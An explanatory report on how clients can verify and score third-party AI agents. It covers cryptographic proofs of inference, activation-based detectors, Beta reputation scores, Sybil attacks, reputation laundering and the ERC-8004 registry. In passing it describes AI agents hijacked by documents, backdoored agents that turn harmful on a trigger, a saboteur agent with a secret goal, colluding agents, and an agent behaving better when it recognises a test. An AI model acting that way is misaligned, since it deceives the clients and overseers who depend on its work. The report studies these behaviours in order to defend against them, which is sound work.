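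Two legal-review agents almost never run the same computation, because they have different models, instructions and reference libraries. A referee therefore can't find the source of a disagreement by repeatedly halving a shared computation. The agents may also honestly disagree about whether a clause is enforceable. *Refereed Learning* (2025) notes that the known protocols don't seem to apply directly even to the simpler problem of judging a model whose workings the referee can't see. The bicycle company could use refereed delegation if it hired two hosting firms to run one published model on its draft, but that would check whether the hosts ran the model correctly, not whether the model's advice was good.

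A looser version of the idea may still help with written work. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) describes a system that compares several chains of reasoning, matches claims about the same fact, and quotes the conflicting passages. A separate checker then examines at most the first three disputes, without seeing the final answers or how many chains supported each. If two reviews of the contract reach opposite conclusions, the assistant could trace the disagreement to whether penalties count towards the cap and pay a lawyer to answer that one question. Unlike refereed delegation, this offers no guarantee, because a judgement can rest on many small differences of emphasis. It also doesn't find mistakes that both reviews share.

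### Cryptographic proofs of a model's output

A contractor can also prove mathematically that it ran a particular computation, without a second contractor or special hardware. Checking the proof is much faster than repeating the computation. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that producing a proof took at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation itself, which ruled out the method for nearly all work with language models.

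The cost has since fallen a lot. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a system that proves what Qwen2.5-32B, a published model with 32 billion parameters, computed from 4,096 tokens of text. The proof takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and costs about 6 cents. Proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model in Solberg's own software. A client can check the proof in about 19 seconds on one processor core.

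The proof shows that a model with specific weights (its parameters), given this prompt and this random seed, produced exactly this reply and stopped where the rules said to stop. A commitment, which works like a hash, identifies the weights. A registry publishes it when the model is released. The commitment must not come from the operator, and anyone can recompute it if the weights are public. The proof would catch an operator that swapped in a cheaper model, altered a sentence or cut the reply short to save money.

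Ordinary rounding isn't repeatable enough to prove, so Solberg did all the arithmetic in whole numbers, which changes the model slightly. The resulting version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely next token as the original 86% of the time. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

Solberg compares Sable with FlashProve, a system that Anthropic developed at about the same time:

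| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | 32.8 billion parameters or less, all published | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| What a proof covers | Every token of the reply, the random choices and the stopping point | By default, one token, which has to be the most likely one |
| Are the weights kept secret? | No, about 19,000 proofs would reveal them | Yes |
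| Size of a proof | 106 to 477 MiB | About 19 MB |

Neither system suits the contract review yet. A company that sells access to a secret model couldn't use Sable without gradually revealing the model, and FlashProve handles only about two pages of text at once.

Methods that need less computation provide weaker proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the operator commits to every intermediate value in the computation, then reveals the values along some paths through the network. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older system to prove a whole run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Because the method checks only some paths, it can miss a small change in the computation.

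Even a perfect proof would cover only part of what the legal-review agent does. Solberg's client has to see the whole prompt, including any instructions the operator added, because the proof applies only to the exact prompt the model received, but the operator may regard those instructions as its main trade secret. The agent also searches for statutes, reads web pages and may call its model dozens of times, and each call would need its own proof. As with attestation, a genuine run of the advertised model can still produce bad legal advice.

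### Detectors that read a model's internals

Some detectors look for misbehaviour in a model's activations, the values it computes internally, instead of in its words. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one called AcMAS. It records the activations at the end of each response, averages them over runs known to be normal, and flags any agent whose activations differ too much from that average.

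AcMAS, which detects compromised agents by reading their activations, scored 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of compromised agents found with the share of alarms that are correct. Detectors that study the pattern of messages between agents scored 0.72. When the agents worked at their own pace instead of in fixed rounds, AcMAS scored 0.93 and the message-pattern detectors scored 0.38. Some of the attacks used text that looked harmless, so reading activations can reveal attacks that reading messages does not.

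The bicycle company could run such a detector on its own assistant if the assistant ran a published model on the company's machines. It can't run one on the legal-review agent, because A2A delivers the agent's answer but not its activations. Even if the operator sent the activations, the company couldn't verify that they came from the same run without sealed hardware or a proof. The company would also need examples of the agent working normally. If the operator had always instructed its agent to favour suppliers, those examples would contain the bias, and the detector would treat it as normal.

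The contractor's written explanation is a poor substitute. Tomašev and colleagues note that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match what happens inside it, and a dishonest operator can edit the explanation. The detector is more useful to an honest operator, who could use it to stop its own agent if one customer's document had hijacked it, before it reviewed the next customer's contract.

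## Estimating reliability from past performance

The bicycle company can't see the legal-review agent's activations, but it can record how the agent's earlier jobs turned out. A contractor's reliability is the probability that it does a given kind of job correctly and within its limits. The company can't observe this probability directly, so it has to estimate it from past results. Trust is the company's estimate for a particular job, together with its willingness to act on that estimate.

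Estimating reliability is simplest for a single client with honest records of its own, since ratings from other clients may be false. Even then, the client should count only jobs that somebody checked. Suppose a contractor fails one job in five and the client checks 50 jobs out of 1,000. The client will find about ten failures. If it counted the 950 unchecked jobs as successes, it would estimate the failure rate at 1% instead of 20%.

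### Counting good and bad jobs

Suppose the company has checked 50 of the legal-review agent's jobs and found 48 good. A rival agent has done five jobs, all good. The rival has the higher success rate, 100% against 96%, but five jobs are not much evidence.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a way to take the amount of evidence into account. Before any jobs, the client treats every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *r* good jobs and *s* bad ones, the plausible values follow a curve called a Beta distribution, whose mean is:

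estimated reliability = (*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

This is the ordinary success rate with one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad job added. The same curve gives an interval that contains the true reliability with 95% probability, if the prior was reasonable:

| Checked jobs | Success rate | Estimated reliability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.025 to 0.975 |
| 5 good | 100% | 6/7 = 0.86 | 0.54 to 0.996 |
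| 48 good, 2 bad | 96% | 49/52 = 0.94 | 0.87 to 0.99 |

On these figures, the rival still has about a 29% chance of being the better agent. For an important contract, though, the company might prefer to compare the lower ends of the intervals, 0.87 and 0.54. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that does this for high-stakes decisions, using a different formula, the Wilson lower bound, which gives 0.87 and 0.57 here.

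Jøsang and Ismail also allow partial credit, so a review that catches the liability cap but misquotes another clause could count as half a good job and half a bad one. A client can also give valuable jobs more weight, which keeps many trivial jobs from dominating the score. But if the company counts one €150,000 contract as ten good jobs, the interval shrinks as though the company had seen ten separate results.

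### When the contractor changes

An operator can replace the model behind its agent overnight, and the old results then describe a different agent. Jøsang and Ismail account for change with a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1. The client multiplies its running totals of good and bad jobs by this factor before adding each new result, so old results gradually count for less.

Suppose an agent does 50 good jobs, then its operator switches to a worse model and the next five jobs are bad:

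| Forgetting factor | Estimate after 50 good jobs | Estimate after the 5 bad ones | Highest estimate possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 0.98 | 0.89 | Approaches 1 |
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.92 |

With a factor of 0.9, the client detects the change quickly, but its totals never exceed ten jobs' worth of evidence. The estimate can't rise above 11/12, or about 0.92, however long the agent works without a mistake, so the client can't distinguish a good agent from an excellent one.

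Recent systems for language-model agents limit the influence of old results in different ways. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) discounts them in a Beta score because agents and their tasks may change over time. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) uses only the latest 100 operations. The shared-memory system discounts results by elapsed time rather than by number of jobs, halving the distance between an agent's score and 0.5 every 30 days. A score of 0.94 would fall to 0.72 after 30 days without work.

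All of these methods require the company to guess how fast the agent changes. If the whole agent runs in an enclave, the company can instead keep every result while the program's hash stays the same and start a new record when the hash changes.

### Rare disasters

An average says little about failures that are rare but very expensive, such as a review that approves a ruinous clause. Suppose the contractor has never had one. If the true chance of a disaster is *p* per job and the jobs are independent, the chance of *n* clean jobs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

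(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. It works well for more than about 30 cases, and the first row below uses the exact calculation:

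| Clean jobs | Failure rate is below (with 95% confidence) | Time needed at one job a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5 weeks |
| 50 | 6% | 1 year |
| 300 | 1% | 6 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Nearly 600 years |

If a disaster would cost the company €200,000, a failure rate of 1% would mean an average loss of €2,000 per review, probably more than the review is worth. Six years of perfect work would not rule out a failure rate that high. One disaster among the *n* jobs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

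Engineers met the same problem with aircraft software, some of which must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if a tester knows only that a program has run for some time without failure, there is a 50% chance that it will run for as long again before it fails. For a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester would first need to see the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

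Other evidence can help, such as a simple design or small changes to a system with a long record. But Littlewood and Strigini show that nearly all the confidence has to come from this evidence. A tester who needs an even chance of a million failure-free hours, and can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe before testing that the system has that chance. The bicycle company has little basis for such a belief about a language model that its operator may change at any time.

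The calculation also assumes that future jobs resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. If the company's 300 clean jobs were all standard purchase orders, the 1% limit applies to purchase orders and not to a supply contract with an annex in Chinese.

The company could test the agent faster by sending it thousands of invented contracts. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test itself is right, including the part that decides which answers are correct. To use 30,000 invented contracts, the company would need a correct review of each one to compare with the agent's. An agent that recognised the test could also take more care than usual.

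### When nobody knows the right answer

So far, the company has known which jobs were done well. With contract reviews it often won't, because checking them takes a lawyer. But if several contractors answer the same questions, the company can estimate each one's accuracy from how often they agree. Dawid and Skene developed this method for patient records, where observers make mistakes and nobody has the true answer (*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, 1979).

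*Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification* (2019) describes a simple version for questions with two possible answers. Each worker has a fixed accuracy, and the workers make their mistakes independently. The client starts with the majority answers and repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

1. Estimate each worker's accuracy, using the current best guesses as the truth.
2. Revise the guesses, giving more weight to the workers who now seem more accurate.

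Suppose three contractors answer a long list of yes-or-no questions about clauses. A and B agree on 74% of them, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Two contractors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are *a* and *b*:

agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If all three do better than chance, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C, so the company has learned how accurate each one is without knowing any correct answers. For example, the probability that A and B are both right or both wrong is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

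Weighting agents' answers by their past accuracy can improve on a majority vote. Suppose A, B and C have been right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, and A answers yes to a new question while B and C answer no. A's answer multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1, or 9. B's answer multiplies the odds of no by 4 and C's by 1.5, or 6 together. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 9 to 6 in favour of yes, a probability of 60%, although the majority said no.

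This method fails when agents collude. Suppose one operator runs both B and C, which always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time, while A is still right 90% of the time. B and C now agree on every question, and A agrees with each of them on 58%. From these rates, the company would estimate that B and C are 100% accurate and A is 58% accurate. It would trust the two colluders completely and nearly ignore the honest expert. Because these wrong estimates fit the data perfectly, the company could not detect the error from the agreement rates.

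*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) reports a related experiment that added colluding workers, who all gave the same random answer, until they supplied half of all the answers. Accuracy fell on every dataset as the number of colluders grew. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) offers a way to find workers who don't fit the model, but for yes-or-no questions it needs at least five distinct honest workers. It also assumes that the adversaries don't base their answers on the honest workers' answers.

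Honest contractors that run the same model can cause the same problem. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a panel of language models that is unanimously wrong shows no disagreement. Using different models may not solve this. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were difficult for all of them.

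The company can guard against this by mixing in some questions that a lawyer has already answered. Contractors who are supposedly 100% accurate but actually 60% accurate would get about eight out of 20 such questions wrong.

The method also suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether a clause exists, better than questions of degree, such as how good a whole review is. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when quality is a matter of degree, sorting work into a few fixed grades leaves an error that more data can't remove.

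### A separate score for each skill

A contractor can be excellent at leases and poor at supply contracts. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example in which half the workers understand one type of question and the rest understand another. The Dawid-Skene method can then do worse than a majority vote, because it assigns each worker a single accuracy across both types.

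The obvious remedy is a separate score for each skill, but the company may have only one or two results for each. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study a compromise that borrows evidence from related skills. The estimate is a weighted mean:

trust for a skill = sum of (weight × number of jobs × average score) ÷ sum of (weight × number of jobs)

Both sums run over all the skills. The skill in question has a weight of 1, and each other skill has a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how much the client borrows from it. Suppose a contractor has reviewed two supply contracts, one of them well, and 40 leases, 38 of them well:

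| Weight of the leases | Calculation | Trust for supply contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate scores) | 1 ÷ 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | (1 + 3.8) ÷ (2 + 4) | 0.80 |
| 1 (one score for everything) | (1 + 38) ÷ (2 + 40) | 0.93 |

Pooling results across skills helps when agents differ a lot from each other, the client has few results per skill, and agents who are good at one skill tend to be good at the others. Xia and Wang simulated 12 agents with four skills and measured regret, the average gap in true ability between the best agent for a skill and the one the client chose. When agents differed a lot and the client had seen one job per skill, regret was 0.107 with pooling and 0.176 with separate scores. The advantage disappeared as the number of jobs grew. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing a fixed amount from other skills' results made the choices slightly worse.

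They then looked for the same effect in published results from AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. The data covered 14 agents, all built on models that are now old, and 168 tasks in seven apps. Different agents did best at phone tasks, payments and music. Choosing the best agent for each app gave an average score of 0.784, compared with 0.743 for using the best overall agent for all of them. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the gain was only 0.01.

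Some of that gain may be luck, because Xia and Wang used the same runs to choose each app's winner and to score it. The gain rose to between 0.06 and 0.09 when they split the tasks by difficulty. They attribute the increase to specialisation that the combined data had hidden, but smaller samples also make it more likely that a winner was ahead by chance.

### Reputation laundering

Borrowing between skills gives an attacker a way to turn a record in easy work into trust for difficult work. Suppose an agent has done *B* lease reviews with an average score of *s*, and no supply contracts at all. If leases have weight *w*, its trust for supply contracts is:

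(*w* × *B* × *s*) ÷ (*w* × *B*) = *s*

Both the weight and the number of jobs cancel out of the score. An agent with one perfect lease review therefore gets a perfect score for supply contracts, even if the client has set the weight very low. The legal-review agent, with 48 good supply contracts out of 50, would score 0.96 on that record and lose the job to the first agent.

Xia and Wang call this laundering. They tested it on the AppWorld agents with a weight of 0.1, adding an attacker that had a perfect record in a note-taking app and no experience of phone tasks. Among the honest agents, the two skills were closely related, so a client had good reason to use an agent's record in one to estimate its reliability in the other. Before the attacker was added, the client chose the best agent for phone tasks and had a regret of 0. Afterwards, it chose the attacker, which couldn't do phone tasks,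 and regret rose to 0.94.

The attacker's record is genuine, so signed certificates and verified test results don't expose it. Limiting how many easy jobs an agent can count doesn't help either, because one is enough. Xia and Wang tested four other defences:

| Defence | Regret under attack |
|---|---|
| Borrow only between skills that go together in the data | 0.94 |
| Cap the borrowed evidence | 0.94 |
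| Flag suspicious agents but take no action | 0.94 |
| Borrow nothing until the agent has done one job in the target skill | 0 |

The last defence is only partial, because an attacker can do one phone task, fail it, and become eligible to borrow again, although the failure then counts against it. After one failed phone task, the attacker needed 64 perfect note-taking jobs to win the work back, which by the formula gives a trust of 6.4 ÷ 7.4, or 0.86. Those 64 jobs were not enough after two or more failures.

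The complete cancellation also depends on the formula leaving out the two imaginary jobs of the Beta system. If they were included, with a weight of 0.1, one perfect lease review would give a trust of 1.1 ÷ 2.1, or 0.52, and the attacker would need 80 such reviews to reach 0.9. Xia and Wang did not test this change, which would make laundering take more jobs but would not prevent it.

Before the bicycle company hires a new agent to review an important supply contract, it can run a test similar to the successful defence. It can send the agent an old supply contract that a lawyer has already reviewed, with the names and prices changed, and compare the agent's review with the lawyer's. One test proves little about reliability, but it gives the company direct rather than second-hand evidence.

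### How good were the checks?

A record of 92% successes means less if the checks were poor. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, compare two invented agents bidding to look for security flaws in a program that handles $10 million:

| | Agent α | Agent β |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging jobs | 500, with 92% successful | 50, with 88% successful |
| Security audits | 10 | 30, with 85% successful |
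| Who checked the audits | An automated scanner | Human experts |

α would rank higher on a single score because it has done far more jobs and has the higher success rate. Chishti and colleagues favour β because its past jobs were the right kind of work and experts checked them.

The effect of a weak check is easy to calculate. Suppose a check passes all good work but also misses a share *m* of bad work. Then:

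true success rate = (observed success rate − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

If the check misses half of all bad work, an observed success rate of 92% means a true rate of 84%. If it misses 80%, the true rate is only 60%. If an expert checks the work and misses 10% of what is bad, an observed rate of 85% means a true rate of 83%. An agent with a lower observed rate can therefore be much more reliable than one with a higher rate.

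AgentReputation records each result with the type of task, the date, the method of checking and the strength of that method, along with any later dispute or reversal. It ranks automated code analysis below running tests, and running tests below review by an expert who actively tries to break the work. The client can then count the supply contracts that passed a lawyer's review and ignore the ones that only the assistant looked over.

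Chishti and colleagues present a design but no experiment, and they acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure how strong a check is. The bicycle company could estimate a check's strength by planting known errors in a few finished reviews and counting how many the checker finds. It should also keep the reviews, so that if a liability problem comes to light two years later, it can change that job's rating from good to bad and recalculate the score.

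### Tests with language-model agents

Several recent systems give language-model agents trust scores that change as they work. *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested one such system on groups of 6, 12 and 18 agents. It ran every agent on DeepSeek-R1 but instructed some to do poor work, some average work and some excellent work. The agents rated each other's answers, and ratings from agents with higher reputations counted for more.

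The system chose agents partly by reputation and partly by a bonus for agents it had seldom tried:

bonus = √(2 × ln(all selections so far) ÷ selections of this agent)

The UCB1 selection rule adds a bonus to each agent's average past score, and the bonus is larger for agents that have been chosen less often. After 100 selections, an agent chosen 50 times gets a bonus of 0.43, and one chosen five times gets 1.36. Without some such bonus, a client might never discover that a new agent is better than the one it usually uses. But each trial of a third-party agent also exposes some of the client's data to an outsider, so the client should try new agents on jobs that reveal little.

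DRF solved more tasks than the systems it was compared with. In groups of 18, it solved 92.9% of coding problems, against 88.3% for the next best system, and 70.5% of logic puzzles, against 66.2%. However, the test was fairly easy because the bad agents were consistently bad, and all agents had the same strict rating instructions, so none set out to give false ratings. Agents' scores also came from other agents' opinions, not from verified results.

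Lou and colleagues' formula for lowering an agent's reputation after a bad job appears to be wrong as printed. It subtracts 0.1 × the agent's score for the job × its reputation, so an agent loses less reputation for worse work. For example, an agent with a reputation of 0.8 would lose 0.04 for a score of 0.5 but only 0.008 for a score of 0.1. Lou and colleagues say they intended worse work to lead to larger losses.

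*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Beta score in which a harmful action counts much more than a safe one. It is designed for agents that behave well until a trigger turns them harmful. When an agent's score falls below 0.3, the system cuts it off and starts a clean copy in its place. In a test with five ordinary coding tasks for every harmful one, the system stopped more than 86% of the attacks that the underlying model had not already refused.

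Even a heavy penalty for harmful actions works slowly against a long good record. Suppose each harmful action counts as 20 bad jobs. Starting from a uniform prior, the estimated reliability of an agent with five good jobs would fall below 0.3 after one harmful action, but an agent with 48 good jobs would need six. A client mainly worried about a single disaster would do better to suspend the agent after the first harmful action, whatever its estimated reliability.

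A good estimate also has to affect what the client does. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate a series of deals, each needing four of the five votes. One agent had a secret goal of making every negotiation fail. The agents kept their trust scores for each other between negotiations, but not their transcripts.

They calculated these scores with the Beta system, with a fixed list of behaviours, or by their own criteria. The agents identified the saboteur within a few negotiations, and the Beta system did so reliably with every model. But the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. When the agents also had explicit instructions on how to use the scores, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose by up to 23 percentage points.

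The bicycle company could therefore put the decision in ordinary software instead of relying on its assistant to interpret a score correctly. The software might allow a contractor to review a supply contract only if the lower end of its interval for supply contracts is at least 0.8, counting only reviews that a lawyer checked. The legal-review agent would qualify if its 50 jobs were all supply-contract reviews that a lawyer had checked. Its rival, which has succeeded at all five of its jobs, would need 11 more without a mistake.

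## Ratings shared among strangers

The bicycle company would need six years of weekly jobs without a disaster to show that the legal-review agent's disaster rate is below 1%. Three hundred companies with one job each could collect the same evidence in a week by pooling their records. A contractor's shared record is its reputation, which also lets a client compare contractors it has never hired.

A shared record depends on reports from other people, though. The company knows which of its own reviews a lawyer checked, but it can't tell whether a stranger who reported a "good" job checked anything. The stranger may also work for the contractor's operator, or may not exist. Suppose the rival agent, with five good jobs and an estimated reliability of 0.86, gets 100 invented good ratings. If the company counts them in the Beta system like its own results, the rival's estimate rises to 106/107,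 or 0.99, above the legal-review agent's 0.94.

*Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) covers three ways to cheat a reputation system: dishonest feedback, Sybil attacks and whitewashing. Dishonest feedback needs only one liar, such as a competitor who gives the legal-review agent a bad rating. The other two rely on identities being easy to create.

### Sybil attacks and whitewashing

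Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), distinguishes an entity, such as a company or a machine, from an identity, the name or key that others know it by. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents several identities as if each belonged to a different entity. For example, the operator of a poor legal agent could open 40 client accounts and use each one to praise the agent.

A client might try to expose fake identities by making each one solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. Douceur proved that this limits the attack but doesn't prevent it. An operator with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants. The client also has to test all the identities at the same time, because otherwise one machine can solve the puzzles one after another.

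Having existing members vouch for new ones doesn't work either. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that a large system needs some central authority to tie identities to entities. In a market for agents, that authority could be an official company register. An open directory may ask only for a cryptographic key, which anyone can create for free.

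Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Suppose an agent has two good ratings and eight bad ones, which give it a score of 3/12, or 0.25, in the Beta system. If its operator registers it again under another name, the score resets to 0.50. A system can remove this advantage by starting newcomers at the bottom, but this also puts honest newcomers there.

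### Weighting ratings by the raters' own scores

A rating system can reduce the influence of fake raters by giving more weight to raters who are themselves well rated. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes such a system for file-sharing networks, where attackers were offering fake files. Every member has to be able to rate and be rated, so the system suits agents that both do work and hire others.

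Each agent first divides its trust among the agents it has dealt with. An agent's share is its good jobs minus its bad ones, or zero if the result is negative, divided by the total for all agents. This prevents a rater from gaining influence by handing out huge scores. The system then recalculates everyone's score until the numbers settle:

new score = (1 − *a*) × sum of (rater's score × share that the rater gives this agent) + *a* × starting trust

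The starting trust goes to a few agents that the system's designers already trust, and a number *a* between 0 and 1 sets how much this starting trust counts.

In an invented network of four agents, A and B are honest, and C and D belong to one operator. A has had nine good jobs from B and one from C, so it gives B 90% of its trust and C 10%. B gives all its trust to A, and C and D give all their trust to each other.

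Without any starting trust (*a* = 0), C and D eventually take everything. In each round they keep what they have and gain another tenth of A's score, and nothing ever flows back. If all four start equal, A and B together hold less than 1% of the trust after 100 rounds. The result is very different if the designers trust A in advance and set *a* to 0.2:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With all four agents | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
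| Without D | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.04 | |

C and D now have 19% of the trust between them. Adding more fake agents to their circle would not increase this total, because trust enters the circle only through A's one good job with C. But inventing D still more than doubles C's own score, as the second row shows. Without D, C would rate nobody, and the system would treat C's trust as going back to A instead of passing back and forth between C and D.

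In simulations, Kamvar and colleagues added malicious members to a network of 63 honest ones, until they made up as much as 70% of the total. When the malicious members acted independently, about 10% of downloads were bad, compared with 5% when there were no attackers. The simulations assumed that scores were calculated correctly. But in the proposed design, members calculate each other's scores and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a group with over 40% of the identities could influence the results. Kamvar and colleagues thought such a large group unlikely unless one attacker created thousands of identities, and suggested charging for entry to prevent that.

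The method also assumes that members who do good work give honest ratings. An operator could run an excellent legal agent whose only dishonest act is to recommend the operator's fraudulent payment agent.

### Why fake identities can beat any symmetric score

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) showed that symmetric reputation functions have this problem. A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the agents are. If two agents swapped names and all their ratings, they would also swap scores. A plain average of all ratings is symmetric, and so is PageRank, the method for ranking web pages that EigenTrust resembles.

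They prove that no symmetric function is proof against Sybil attacks, except trivial ones that give everyone the same score. In the proof, an attacker whose agent ranks tenth invents a copy of every agent and client in the network, then has the copies rate each other exactly as the originals do. The real and fake halves now have the same pattern of ratings, so a symmetric function must give the top agent and its copy the same score. The attacker owns that copy and is now tied for first place.

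An attacker does not need to copy a whole market. Loiseau's lecture course *Network Economics* (2016) states that no symmetric rating function is safe, even if each attacker can add only one fake identity.

Clients can avoid this problem by each calculating reputation from their own viewpoint. The attacker's copy of the market would include a fake bicycle company, but the real company knows which one it is. If it counts only evidence that connects to its own past dealings, the fake contractors get no score because nothing links them to the company. The drawback is that a contractor no longer has one public score, since each client may calculate a different one.

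Treating some agents as special doesn't by itself stop agents from gaining through fake identities. EigenTrust trusts A in advance, and C still gained by inventing D. Loiseau distinguishes two standards for methods that start from a particular point in the network. The first is that fake identities can't raise an agent's score, and the second is that they can't raise its rank. Scores based on maximum flow, which limits trust by the capacity of the connections, meet only the first, because an agent may still rise in rank by cutting off a path that its rivals depend on. Ranking agents by their shortest path from the client meets both.

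### An open registry in practice

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating agents on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. It has three parts:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The number is a token that the owner can transfer, so a buyer can take over an agent's identity along with its ratings.
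- The reputation registry lets anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators post a rating, with labels for what it measures.
- The validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch on 29 January to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry in use on any of the three.

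| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
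| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The 173,473 registrations greatly overstate the number of agents for hire. More than half of those on Ethereum had no link to a file, and a listed service does not necessarily work. The excess is not always a sign of fraud. For example, one account on Base, associated with the platform Nookplot, registered 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them to other addresses.

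The ratings are hard to interpret. Some reviewers use a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label, and some use the rating field to report an agent's revenue in dollars. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings, depending on the blockchain, had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Even a claimed proof of payment is not much help, because the registry doesn't check it.

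The registry's built-in summary is a plain average of the selected ratings, and a rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9. One new rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this but would not make manipulation expensive. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of perfect ratings needed to raise the average to 90 is:

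*n* × (90 − *m*) ÷ (100 − 90)

An agent with four ratings that average 70 would need eight more ratings. The median agent needed only one, so each cost in the table is the fee for posting a single rating.

The sums at stake were also small. Among agents on Base that Xiong and colleagues could link to payments, the median agent had received $0.70, though that is still 259 times the cost of the fake rating. The standard warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks and leaves clients or outside services to choose which reviewers to count. But Xiong and colleagues report that the reputation systems meant to identify good reviewers don't exist yet.

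### How the study identified coordinated reviewers

A new blockchain address usually needs money to pay its first fees. Xiong and colleagues traced who had first funded each reviewer's address, then who had funded that funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source, including across different blockchains.

This method can flag honest people. Thousands of unrelated customers can share a first funder because the same currency exchange sent them money, and so can people who get their starting money from the same platform. Xiong and colleagues excluded funding by smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they do not describe excluding exchanges' wallets. The method can also miss attackers who fund each address from a different source.

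Some reviewers' behaviour supports the suspicion. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 reviewers. Each reviewer gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never used their addresses again.

Automated ratings can be honest, since a monitoring service might rate thousands of agents from several addresses. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base. This doesn't look like a single campaign to promote bad agents. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the bicycle company would be unwise to rely on ratings that cost less than six cents to post and seldom come with evidence that a job took place.

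### Following the money from a client's own suppliers

A payment to an honest company is harder to fake than a rating, because the payer loses the money. Post, Shah and Mislove's *Bazaar* (2011) applied this idea to online marketplaces. It calculated how much trust could flow between a buyer and a seller through a network of past successful sales, and treated a new sale as risky if its price exceeded that amount.

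Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, adapted the idea to rank contractors for AI agents. They did the work at Circle, which issues the digital currency used for most of the payments they studied. Their system looks for paths with three links:

client → provider the client has already paid → another customer of that provider → new provider

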